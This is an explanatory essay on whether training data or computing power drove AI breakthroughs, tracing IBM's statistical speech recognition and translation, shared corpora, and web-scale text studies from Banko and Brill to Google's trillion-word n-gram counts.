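# Datasets or compute: what drove the breakthroughs in AI

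## What it means for data or compute to drive a breakthrough

Most current AI systems learn from examples (the data), using computing power (the compute) and a method of learning (the algorithm). All three have grown or improved enormously since the 1970s. Some researchers argue that data drove the major advances, which came when a new collection of examples appeared, such as a set of speech recordings, a large body of web text or the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested in a short 2016 online essay, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, that datasets "might be the key limiting factor" on the way to human-level AI. The AI researcher Jack Morris went further in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), arguing that each of the four big breakthroughs behind today's chatbots opened up a new source of data, while the underlying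 ideas were decades old. The rival view is that methods that had long existed began to work once computers became fast and cheap enough.

Both essays argue mainly that datasets mattered more than algorithms. Neither compares data with compute, so they leave open the possibility that compute drove the breakthroughs. Morris even expects YouTube video to become a useful source once models are more efficient or computers more powerful. In that case, the data already exists and compute is lacking.

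Whether data or compute drove a breakthrough matters to historians of AI, who want to explain why results came when they did and not ten years earlier. Forecasters have to choose which of the two to measure when they estimate how near a future system is. Laboratories have to divide a budget between chips and the people, licences and software that produce training data, and researchers were already disagreeing about that division in 2016. Clark (2016) reported in an AI research newsletter that Nando de Freitas of Google DeepMind worried that £20,000 bought three machines, when typical company experiments ran on hundreds or thousands. François Chollet of Google replied that hardware was "the least of our worries" and that good open datasets mattered far more.

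### Data, compute, algorithms and breakthroughs

A dataset is a collection of examples from which a system learns, and a dataset of text or speech is called a corpus. In some datasets, people label each example with the right answer, such as "zebra" for a photograph of a zebra. Plain text doesn't need labels, because a model can learn by predicting each word from the words before it. The content of a dataset matters as well as its size, so a billion words of court judgments will teach a model little about cooking.

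Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act ties some legal duties to it, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate it. One way is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. For example, training an image generator for 200,000 chip-hours, on chips capable of 300 trillion operations a second but running at half that rate, takes about 10²³ FLOP.

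The algorithm consists of the model's structure and the procedure that trains it. A better algorithm may reach the same performance with less compute or fewer examples, or may do something that no earlier algorithm could do, however much compute or data it had.

"Breakthrough" is harder to define. Wissner-Gross used the most publicized advances of thirty years, while Morris used the paradigm shifts that changed how the field worked. A workable definition that combines the two is a result on a recognised task that clearly exceeds those of earlier systems and leads other groups to change their methods. This definition leaves out the gradual gains between breakthroughs, which may add up to more than the breakthroughs do. It also favours inputs that arrive all at once, such as datasets, which have release dates, over compute, which has grown year by year and can seldom be tied to a particular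 day.

### How a model learns, and what the learning costs

Timothy B. Lee explains training with the example of handwritten digits in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, his history of the field in Understanding AI. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel in a picture of a "2" and produces ten probabilities, one for each digit. These are useless at first because the parameters start at random values. Backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first, finding whether raising or lowering each parameter would bring the output closer to the right answer, and each parameter is adjusted slightly in that direction. After thousands or millions of pictures, the network usually gives the correct digit a high probability.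 A language model learns in the same way from tokens, which are units of text of roughly three quarters of an English word, and the right answer is the next token.

The cost of all this follows from a short count. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training. On the way forward each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The way back costs twice as much, because the procedure needs two results at every layer: how the error depends on the parameters, and how it depends on the numbers that came in from the layer before. That adds 2 and 2. The total compute C is therefore

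C = 6 × N × D

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and developers still use it. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model that writes code, derives the factor of 6 in the same way, and *TESSERA v2* (2026) applies the rule to a model for observing the Earth. The rule is approximate because it omits the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage. That computation stays small as long as the model's internal width is well above a twelfth of the passage's length in tokens. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, instead counts all the major operations with a script and arrives at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the version with 70 billion parameters. The European Commission accepts any estimate that is accurate to within 30 percent.

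Training a model of a given size on more text also takes more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. A table in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training text, includes two models with 8 billion parameters each. One was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the other on 36 trillion, which took 7.2 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. If the second model performs better, either its data or its compute could be the reason, since both are 2.4 times as large.

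Compute can also rise without any new text, either because the model is larger or because it goes through the same text again. D counts tokens processed, so a token that the model processes twice counts twice, as *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) explains. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. A single pass would have used about 10²¹ FLOP, while the whole run used 1.5 × 10²³. A laboratory can also change the data without changing C by replacing one corpus with another of the same size, and any difference in the result then comes from the data.

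The boundaries between the inputs also blur in two ways. First, compute can produce data. When a model writes text for its own training, each token it writes takes a further 2 operations per parameter, and a developer who generates a hundred samples to keep the best ten has used compute on all hundred. Second, algorithms can change how much compute each token takes. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Trinity Large, another model in the *ÜberWeb* table, has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion at a time, so its training on 17 trillion tokens works out to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would have taken about thirty times as much compute.

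### Four senses of "driver"

People who write that an input "drove" a breakthrough may mean any of four things, and they often slide from one to another.

People who say that data or compute drove a breakthrough may mean that the result would not have happened without it. But a breakthrough usually has more than one necessary input. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, needed the ImageNet dataset, but Understanding AI records that it would also have been impossible without CUDA, the Nvidia software that opened graphics chips to other kinds of calculation. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, described the moment as the first convergence of neural networks, big data and computing on graphics chips.

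People who say that data or compute drove a breakthrough may mean that it was the last necessary input to arrive. That explains when the breakthrough happened, but not how much each input contributed to it.

A third meaning is that the input accounts for most of the improvement from the old system to the new. Only measurement can establish this, which requires that the effects of the inputs be separable enough to measure.

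Finally, the input that drives a breakthrough may mean the one whose increase would help most now. De Freitas and Chollet were arguing about this, and a laboratory needs to know it when deciding how to spend its money. The answer changes as the inputs grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that performance improves steadily with model size, data or compute "when not bottlenecked by the other two", and that enlarging only the model or only the dataset soon brings diminishing returns.

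A hypothetical example shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose a laboratory wants a program that reads the handwriting in old parish registers. Archivists misread 10 words in 100, and everyone would consider a lower error rate a breakthrough. The laboratory gets a better algorithm in 2000 and a computer 100 times as powerful in 2008. In 2011 an archive releases 10,000 transcribed pages, where the laboratory had only 1,000. To keep compute fixed, the laboratory has the program go through the new pages 4 times instead of the old ones 40 times. It then runs two tests, removing one improvement in each.

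| Set-up | Words misread per 100 |
|---|---|
| 1998: old algorithm, small computer, 1,000 pages | 60 |
| 2000: new algorithm, small computer, 1,000 pages | 50 |
| 2008: new algorithm, large computer, 1,000 pages | 18 |
| 2011: new algorithm, large computer, 10,000 pages | 9 |
| Test: new algorithm, small computer, 10,000 pages | 40 |
| Test: old algorithm, large computer, 10,000 pages | 25 |

All three inputs were necessary, because the program does worse than the archivists if any one is removed. Data arrived last, so a newspaper would reasonably date the breakthrough to the archive's release. Compute contributed the most, 32 of the 51 points of improvement. If the laboratory can afford one more project now, the most helpful would be an algorithm that guesses an illegible word from its neighbours, which would bring the figure from 9 to 5. Doubling the computer's power would bring it to 8.5,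 and doubling the pages would bring it to 8.

The shares in the table depend on how they are measured. Adding the new algorithm removed 10 errors, but taking it out of the finished program adds 16. The two figures differ because the inputs work together, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit for their joint effect. Compute has the largest share by either measure here (32 or 31), but in real cases the two measures may disagree about which input contributed most.

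### What counts as evidence

Wissner-Gross relied on the delay in years between the publication of an algorithm, or the release of a dataset, and the result that used it. As the parish registers show, delays can help identify which input came last, but they reveal very little about how much each input contributed. Learning curves plot a system's error against the amount of data or compute used, and the slope at the end of the curve indicates how far the error would fall with more of either. Researchers have since fitted equations to such curves.

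Statistical attribution uses the results of many systems over many years to estimate the share of improvement associated with each input. These shares are hard to separate because most successive systems used more data and more compute at once, partly because training a model of a given size on more data takes more compute (C = 6ND). An ablation avoids this problem by changing one ingredient at a time and training again, as in the two tests above. It provides the most direct evidence of the five kinds, but retraining takes a lot of compute, and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

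The remaining kind of evidence is comparison between fields. Anyone can rent the same chips, whether to study proteins or to train robots, but the amount of training data differs greatly between fields. If fields with plentiful data advance while fields with little data lag on the same hardware, that supports the view that data drove the breakthroughs, provided the tasks are similarly difficult.

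Some forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, treat each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute yet used on one system as a "trial", or another chance of success. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives a central estimate of a 15 percent chance of AGI by 2036 using these trials, and 4 percent using calendar years as trials instead. The higher estimate assumes that compute drives progress. If breakthroughs depend on new datasets instead, a rapid rise in compute brings fewer chances of success than the forecast assumes.

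## 1970s to 1990s: speech recognition and translation learn from recordings and text

In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers tried to make computers recognise speech or translate text by storing patterns for them to match or writing rules for them. In 1952, Bell Labs' Audrey machine recognised spoken digits by comparing each sound with a stored template (Green, 2026, reviewing Xiaochang Li's history of the field, *Divination Engines*). John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, thought such work had no scientific basis. A committee he led persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation in 1966 (Liberman, 2010, *Fred Jelinek*). Three years later, Pierce wrote that a machine for general dictation would need a native speaker's knowledge of English. When ARPA, the defence research agency now called DARPA, funded speech recognition again in 1971, most of its contractors tried to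 supply that knowledge through hand-written rules.

IBM, by contrast, chose to work on speech recognition because the problem needed so much compute. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the company feared computers would soon be powerful enough for every customer, and that someone proposed speech recognition because it "would require lots of computing cycles". IBM set up a group in 1972, and Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist from Cornell University, took charge of it that summer. Very little text existed in machine-readable form at the time.

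### Replacing rules with two probabilities

The group treated a speaker as someone sending a sentence down a noisy line. The recogniser receives a recording A and has to find the string of words W that the speaker most probably said. By Bayes' rule, this is the W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying W would produce the sound A. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say W at all. "Two" and "too" sound the same, so only the language model can distinguish them.

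IBM's acoustic model was a hidden Markov model. In a Markov process, the probability of each event depends only on the event before it. Andrei Markov tested the idea in 1913 on the letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, according to the introduction to Li's *Divination Engines* (2026). A timeline in Wired (2000) dates the hidden version to 1967, when L. E. Baum and colleagues developed it at a defence research institute in Princeton.

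IBM first converted a recording into a string of symbols from a set of 200, one for each hundredth of a second. The model of a word is a row of states, roughly one or more for each sound. At every step the model produces a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the current state, and then either stays in that state or moves to the next. The states are called "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the symbols.

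Suppose a model of the word "two" has two states, T and OO, each of which produces either a hiss or a hum. T produces a hiss 80 percent of the time and OO 10 percent, and the model is equally likely to stay in a state or move on. The recording is hiss, hum, hum. The model could have passed through T, T, OO, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.036, or through T, OO, OO, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.162, so the total probability of the recording is 0.198. Under a model of the made-up word "oot", which has the same states in reverse order, the probability is 0.0055. The recording is therefore 36 times as probable under the model of "two".

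Training finds these percentages from recordings. It starts with rough values, uses them to estimate how probable each state was at each moment, recounts the symbols using those probabilities, and repeats this until the values settle. Nobody has to mark where each sound begins and ends. More recordings help because each state has 200 symbol probabilities to estimate, and training treats any symbol missing from a short recording as impossible.

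The shortage became worse when IBM began to model each sound separately for every pair of neighbouring sounds. With about 50 sounds, there are 50³ = 125,000 combinations. Twenty minutes of speech yields 120,000 symbols, less than one per combination. Jelinek calls 125,000 models an intolerable number both to use and to estimate, so the problem was one of compute as well as data. The group therefore merged similar combinations.

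For the language model, a linguist in the group offered to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group turned to trigrams, in which the probability of each word depends only on the two words before it. This is an n-gram model with n = 3, and its basic estimate is a ratio of two counts from a training text:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = C(w₁ w₂ w₃) / C(w₁ w₂)

If "need these" occurs 50 times in the text and "four" follows it 10 times, the probability of "four" after "need these" is 0.2. The computational linguist Bob Moore heard Jelinek explain this in 1984 and was sure that it "could not possibly be useful", as he recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*.

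The main difficulty is that most sequences never occur in the training text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion sequences of three, and a text of 100 million words can contain at most 100 million of them, less than 0.1 percent. A probability of zero would guarantee an error whenever a speaker used a new sequence. IBM therefore blended three estimates, based on the previous two words, the previous word alone, and no previous words:

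λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is the frequency in the training text, and the weights λ add up to 1. If "need these four" never occurs but "four" often follows "these", the sequence still gets a reasonable probability. As the text grows, more three-word sequences appear and their counts become more reliable. IBM also tried more elaborate language models, which worked better, but Jelinek thought the extra complexity was hard to justify once the internet provided enormous amounts of text.

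### What the computers could and could not run

Counting trigrams takes a single pass through the text, but searching for the best sentence is much harder because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ strings of ten words. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, write that the fastest computer available for routine speech research in 1976 was a PDP-10 with 4 megabytes of memory, and that it was adequate only for highly constrained tasks, where few words could come next.

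The IBM group's first test sentences came from an artificial grammar with a perplexity of about 7, meaning that the recogniser faced roughly seven equally likely words at each point. In about 1978 the group moved on to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. It planned to combine several array processors, machines that perform the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and promised management a system that ran in nearly real time by 1984. To make the task manageable, the group required speakers to pause between words and trained a separate acoustic model for each person. It also used a search method that it knew could miss the best answer.

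The result was Tangora, named after a champion typist. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) describes a version that ran on a personal computer with added signal processors, although the group had developed the programs on an IBM mainframe. Each new user read 100 sentences aloud, which took about 20 minutes. Seven members of the group then tested it by reading sentences from business documents. The 5,000-word version got 2.9 percent of words wrong on sentences within its vocabulary, at a perplexity of 160. The 20,000-word version got 5.4 percent wrong on harder sentences, at a perplexity of 250.

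Averbuch and colleagues also ran the smaller version on the harder sentences, and it got 10.2 percent wrong. The improvement to 5.4 percent came from the larger version's bigger vocabulary, not from more recordings of the user, since both versions learned a user's voice from the same 20 minutes. To keep up with the speaker, the larger version used four sets of signal processors instead of two. They wrote that adding still more processors would make recognition both faster and more accurate, which is unusually direct evidence that compute limited a system of the period. The algorithm may also deserve some credit, since Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1988), in *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition*, attributed Tangora's accuracy and ease of training largely to hidden Markov models.

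Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program for ordinary computers, took 15 years to develop. Its central method, hidden Markov models, was ready long before customers could afford the hardware to run it. James Baker, who led the work, had been using these models for speech since the 1970s. Huang and colleagues, including Baker, say that Dragon's algorithms weren't more accurate than those of its rivals but gave better results for their cost. The company consistently aimed to build the best recogniser that the desktop computers of the day could run in real time.

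### "There's no data like more data"

Speech researchers credit this saying to Robert Mercer, a physicist who joined IBM in September 1972, but it is uncertain when he first said it. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Signal Symbol Measure Model* treats it as the IBM group's mandate from 1972. Jelinek doesn't mention it in his memoir, and Huang and colleagues use it as a heading without naming Mercer.

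Whatever its date, the saying describes how the group worked. Its members told Li that they had more computing power than anyone else and, "even more importantly", more training data. According to Li's account in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* (Issues in Science and Technology), much of the text came from an antitrust case against IBM that lasted from 1969 to 1982. The company had filled a warehouse with keypunch operators, who typed more than 100,000 pages of testimony onto punched cards. The group turned this into a training corpus of around 100 million words. That is up to 1,000 words a page, which is a lot for typed testimony, so the corpus may have been smaller or have included other text. Even a quarter of that size would have been unusually large when so little digital text existed.

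In 1987 the group also paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the grammatical structure of a large number of English sentences. Jelinek wanted quantity above all, "possibly at some expense of quality". He preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists for the job because he assumed the native speakers' mistakes would cancel out.

In passages that Green quotes from *Divination Engines*, Li nevertheless argues that IBM adopted data-intensive techniques before it had the data for them, because it wanted to create demand for more powerful computers. Li says the techniques then created a demand for data. On this account, IBM's plentiful computing power made the approach attractive, but a shortage of text limited how well it worked.

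### Translation from the Canadian parliamentary record

In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, it looked for the English sentence E that maximized P(F | E) × P(E), as if the author had thought in English and a noisy line had turned the words into French. The language model, P(E), could be estimated from English text alone, but P(F | E) required the same sentences in both languages. Canada's parliament published its proceedings, the Hansard, in English and French, and Jelinek describes finding them as lucky.

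In *Whether Something Works*, Mitchell follows the English word "starred" through training. At the start, every French word is equally likely to be its translation. In pairs of sentences where "starred" appears on the English side, "marquées d'un astérisque" keeps appearing on the French side while most other words change. Each round of training raises the probability of that connection, and the remaining French words become linked to the other English words. A phrase that occurs in only one pair of sentences can't be compared across pairs in this way, so a longer record gives better translations.

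An anonymous reviewer for the 1988 Coling conference on computational linguistics recommended rejecting IBM's work on statistical translation. The reviewer noted that Warren Weaver had recognised the statistical approach by 1949, almost forty years earlier, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." IBM still presented its results at the conference, according to Mitchell, and *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) later set out the full mathematics. In 1949 Weaver had neither a large machine-readable bilingual text nor a computer that could have processed one, so it is impossible to tell from the delay whether data or computing power was decisive.

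The Hansard did not immediately put IBM ahead of its rivals. *Developments in MT Research in the US* (Wilks, 1993) found that IBM's statistical system had done better than many sceptics expected but had not equalled SYSTRAN, an established rule-based system. By 1992 IBM was itself adding grammatical steps to make French and English sentences more alike, such as undoing the inverted word order of questions. At a debate that year in which each speaker defended the approach he did not practise, Ron Kaplan argued that the statistical side would go further because computing power was growing exponentially.

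### Shared recordings and common scoring

Outside IBM, data was harder to get. In 1987, Jelinek visited DARPA to argue that the United States needed a large public corpus. He advised against keeping it at IBM because owners of text would charge such a rich company too much. IBM donated its Hansard, with the matching sentences paired, in 1989. Jelinek's proposal eventually led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, Cieri, Liberman, Cho and colleagues (2022) write that the consortium began in 1992 because limited access to shareable data was holding up research.

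DARPA meanwhile paid for recordings that any of its research groups could use. TIMIT, from the late 1980s, contains about five hours of sentences read by 630 people. A dataset from the early 1990s contains about 80 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, and Wissner-Gross's 2016 essay pairs it with a 1994 speech-recognition result. Switchboard, recorded in 1990 and 1991, contains about 260 hours of telephone conversations between strangers. By around 2006, the best systems got about 3 percent of words wrong on the newspaper readings and about 20 percent on telephone conversations. Conversation was harder, even with the larger dataset, because people talking to each other hesitate, interrupt and slur their words, so the number of hours recorded is a poor guide to progress unless the task stays the same.

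Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, gave every group the same training and test material and had a program count the errors. Liberman calls this the "common task method". It was meant to reassure sceptics such as Pierce, but it also let newcomers start without collecting their own data and gave funders proof of gradual progress. The statistician David Donoho has argued that such competitions were central to the success of machine learning. He treats the shared dataset as one part of them, along with the competing teams and a neutral referee.

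A shared corpus gives researchers both material to train systems on and a way to compare them. When every team trains on the same recordings, none can win by having more of them. This fits Liberman's account, which attributes the long-run gains to many small algorithmic improvements "without any major breakthroughs". On that view, common scoring mattered because it showed researchers which changes to keep. But larger collections did make some new abilities possible. Sphinx, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in 1987, could recognise the speech of people it had never heard before, whereas Tangora needed 20 minutes of training with each user. Huang and colleagues say the key was training on more speech from a large number of speakers.

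Li is more sceptical about the scores, arguing in another passage quoted by Green that statistical methods had an advantage because they produced "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively". If so, the falling error rates partly reflect a choice of tasks that suited these methods. This objection is weaker for dictation, where the test is close to what a user wants, than for translation, where an automatic score can miss a change of meaning.

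Shared corpora and cheaper chips eased university laboratories' shortages of data and compute in the same years, so the spread of statistical methods in the 1990s doesn't show which mattered more. IBM's earlier lead doesn't show it either, because the company had more of both than its competitors. The IBM researchers themselves thought data mattered more. Their view deserves weight, but they worked where computing was most plentiful, so they were most likely to notice a shortage of data.

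## 2001 to 2009: web text and the unreasonable effectiveness of data

The shared corpora of the 1990s let laboratories compare their methods but kept training sets small. Researchers working on grammar, spelling and word meaning still trained their programs on about a million words of English, partly to keep results comparable and partly because labelling text cost money. By 2001, the web contained more than 500 billion words, by some estimates. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research wanted a better grammar checker, and they tried giving an existing algorithm far more text before trying to improve the algorithm.

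### A billion words to tell "then" from "than"

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested programs that fill a gap in a sentence by choosing between words people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". Any carefully edited text provides labels for this task without extra labeling work, because its writers and editors have already chosen the right words. Most tasks lack such ready-made labels. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill estimated that having people check the part of speech of every word in a billion-word corpus would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million.

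They compared four simple learners. Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities of the surrounding clues as if the clues were independent. The perceptron and winnow give each clue a weight and correct the weights after a mistake, the perceptron by adding and winnow by multiplying. These three used the words near the gap and short phrases around it. The memory-based learner used only the word before and the word after, and chose the candidate that appeared between them most often in the training text.

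Each learner trained on a million words, then on five million, and so on up to a billion, drawn from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. The billion-word set was a thousand times larger than any used before for this task. Banko and Brill tested the learners on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text. Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of words, rose by a roughly equal amount each time the training text grew tenfold, and was still rising at a billion words. In the companion study, which tried a slightly different group of learners, the worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million.

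The ranking of the methods changed too. The memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, probably because two neighbouring words provide limited information, however many examples a program has seen. So the choice of algorithm still mattered, but a comparison on a million words was a poor guide to which algorithm would do best on a billion.

Banko and Brill also sorted by hand a sample of the mistakes that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of them, the sentence contained a useful clue that had never appeared in training, so more text might have helped. In 42 percent, the clues available to the program weren't enough to settle the choice, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", so more text wouldn't have helped.

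Compute grew along with the text, so the rising curves can't separate their effects. One learner in the companion study couldn't run on more than 100 million words. Another experiment by Banko and Brill comes closer to separating the effects of data and compute. They trained ten versions of naive Bayes on random resamplings of a million correctly labelled words. All ten then filled the gaps in a much larger text, and the examples on which they agreed became extra training data.

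| Training text | Accuracy, then/than | Accuracy, among/between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct labels | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus 10 million labelled by the program | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| The same, plus 100 million labelled by the program | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus 500 million labelled by the program | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words with correct labels | 98.8% | 90.2% |

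With 500 million extra words whose labels were guessed, the program had 61 percent as many examples of "then" and "than" as the full billion words supplied, and 43 percent as many of "among" and "between". Training on them must have taken roughly half as much computing as training on the full billion, yet accuracy ended slightly below its starting point for the first pair and barely above it for the second. In this small test, at least, most of the gain came from correct labels, and processing hundreds of millions of words with guessed labels barely helped.

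### Google counts a trillion words

In 2005 Franz Och of Google gave a talk to machine translation researchers. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), one of whom was in the room, describe it in *First Tragedy, then Parse*. Och showed a bar chart in which translation quality rose with every increase in the number of training words. The final bar represented a system trained on well over a trillion words, using more than a thousand processor cores. Google had enlarged only the training text for the language model, P(E) in IBM's formula, and that text doesn't need to be translated. Researchers in the audience feared that years of their work had become irrelevant.

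A year later Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, announced that Google would share counts from 1,024,908,267,229 words of public web pages. The six DVDs listed 13.6 million distinct words that occurred at least 200 times and more than a billion five-word sequences that occurred at least 40 times, along with shorter sequences. They gave a count for each entry, such as 5,331 for "serve as the initial" and 1,390 for "serve as the inspiration", but did not include the running text.

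Franz and Brants repeated Mercer's saying about more data, but they also credited "the vast power of Google's datacenters". They hoped the counts would let research groups take part "no matter how large or small their computing resources". Because Google had already collected and counted the text, its release gave those groups the results of its computation as well as data.

The counts had flaws. In Google's published sample, an exclamation mark follows "ceramics company" 4,432 times and a full stop only 92 times, which looks like one advertisement copied across thousands of pages. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) built a replacement from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept even the sequences that occurred only once, and still had 975 billion tokens after removing duplicates. Large language models built this way improved translations by 0.5 to 1.4 points on BLEU, a score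 from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones.

### Stupid Backoff

Google's translation system used still more text. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained its language model on about 2 trillion tokens. At that size, the standard ways of assigning probabilities to unseen word sequences required much more computation. The best of them, Kneser-Ney smoothing, takes a little probability from sequences that occur in the text and shares it among those that don't. It also counts how many different words each word follows. "Angeles" is frequent but follows only "Los", so Kneser-Ney gives it a low probability everywhere else.

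Brants and colleagues left all of this out and called the result Stupid Backoff. When a three-word sequence occurs in the text, the score S of its last word is the same ratio of counts as in IBM's trigrams. When it doesn't occur, the program drops the earliest word and multiplies by a fixed penalty α:

S(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = α × S(w₃ | w₂)

Suppose "need these four" never occurs, "four" follows "these" 3 percent of the time, and α is 0.4. The score is then 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012. Such scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't true probabilities, but translation only requires comparing candidates' scores.

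Boyd-Graber's University of Maryland lecture *Language Models* (2011) lists five rounds of distributed processing for Kneser-Ney and three for Stupid Backoff. Kneser-Ney gave better translations when text was limited, but Stupid Backoff caught up as the text grew and, in Boyd-Graber's reading of the results, overtook it.

Much of the crude method's advantage was that it saved computing, so its success was not simply a victory of data over clever algorithms. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in a patent application with the same title as their paper, say that the program can skip the calculation that makes probabilities add up to 1 and can conveniently divide the work among machines. When software and hardware improved, the more elaborate method, Kneser-Ney, became practical again, and Buck and colleagues applied it to all 975 billion of their tokens.

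Each doubling of the text brought a nearly constant gain in BLEU, even at 2 trillion tokens. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes the same pattern in statistical translation generally, for both single-language text and paired translations. Each gain therefore requires twice as much additional text as the one before. Going from 1 billion words to 2 trillion takes 11 doublings, and another 11 would require about 4 quadrillion words.

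### The argument of Halevy, Norvig and Pereira

In 2009 *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira at Google, made a general argument from results like these. Machine learning had done best at speech recognition and translation, even though these are harder than sorting documents by topic. The paper attributed this success to the large training sets "in the wild" that people create when they transcribe and translate for their own purposes. News agencies and the European Union, for example, produce large amounts of translated text as part of their regular work. People don't routinely mark the grammar of sentences, so a grammar corpus needs paid experts, who are slow and often disagree.

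Halevy and colleagues argue that memorising examples works well when they are plentiful. Translation systems at the time consisted mostly of huge tables of phrases and their translations. Their builders added a general rule only where it did better than the table, as it did for dates and numbers. Halevy and colleagues concluded that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models based on less ..."

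Halevy and colleagues argue that memorising examples can be enough for many tasks, even though a language allows infinitely many sentences. People care about only a finite number of distinctions, they reason, so a billion or so examples cover nearly everything that matters. They suggest that a task often has a threshold of data below which a method fails and above which the same method works.

*Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs*, first published by Hays and Efros in 2007, describes a program that fills holes in photographs, such as the gap left by cutting out a garbage truck. The program summarises each picture by its colours and the directions of its edges in a coarse grid. It finds the scenes most similar to the damaged photograph, cuts a fitting patch from one of them and blends it in. The first results, with 10,000 photographs, were "very discouraging", but quality improved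 sharply with a million. The final collection held 2.3 million. Twenty viewers, asked to spot the fakes, took 37 percent of the program's pictures for real photographs, compared with 10 percent for an earlier method that used only the damaged picture. They judged 87 percent of the real photographs to be real.

This is weak evidence for a threshold. The two collections differ in size by a factor of 100, and a steady improvement with every doubling would also look like a leap to someone who compared only those two sizes. Banko and Brill measured performance at many intermediate sizes and found a smooth rise, as other researchers later did for image recognition. There may still be a threshold for users, since a photo editor is of little use until a fair share of its results look real.

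The claim about simple models has a different weakness, which is that it rests on comparing a simple model with a sophisticated one that has less data. The comparison shows that data can outweigh sophistication, but a sophisticated model with the same trillion words might do better still. Halevy and colleagues also warn that discarding rare events is almost always a mistake, because individually rare events are common taken together. Yet the trillion-word corpus they praise for capturing "very rare aspects of human behavior" omits every five-word sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times.

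### Words whose frequency did not settle

Seven years earlier, Curran and Osborne had tested Banko and Brill's optimism in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, using the simplest statistic available, the frequency of single words. They combined three collections of news text into a corpus of 1.145 billion words. Every 5 million words, they compared each word's frequency so far with its frequency in the whole corpus.

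Most of the very common words, such as "the" and "of", came within about 10 percent of their final frequency after the first 5 million words. "Speculation" took about 800 million words to get that close. "Tightness" occurred 2,652 times, and its frequency still hadn't settled by the end of the text. Curran and Osborne attributed this to words occurring in bursts. A word may be rare for years and then appear in story after story, so a count that treats every occurrence as independent can mislead, however long the text. They concluded that large corpora require more work on models, including ones that account for topic.

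Curran and Osborne's result depends partly on the order of the text. They kept the articles in sequence, one collection after another, so some of the drift may reflect a change of newspaper. They chose not to shuffle them because that would have hidden the bursts that anyone collecting text will meet. A more serious limit is that programs seldom need the frequency of a single word. Choosing between "then" and "than" depends on the words nearby, and accuracy on that task kept rising up to a billion words. Curran and Osborne expected large corpora to improve many systems. Their finding counts against the idea that enough text makes modelling unnecessary, but only weakly against the idea that more text helps.

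### Text and computers

Halevy and colleagues compare data with clever models and never with compute, but the methods they recommend need more compute as the data grows. They favour counting words partly because the time required is proportional to the amount of text and the work is easy to divide among machines. Google's trillion words therefore took a million times as much counting as the million-word Brown Corpus, a standard collection from the 1960s. Hays and Efros's photograph program needed computing every time someone used it. A single processor would have taken about 74 minutes per picture, so they used 15 processors to cut the time to about 5 minutes.

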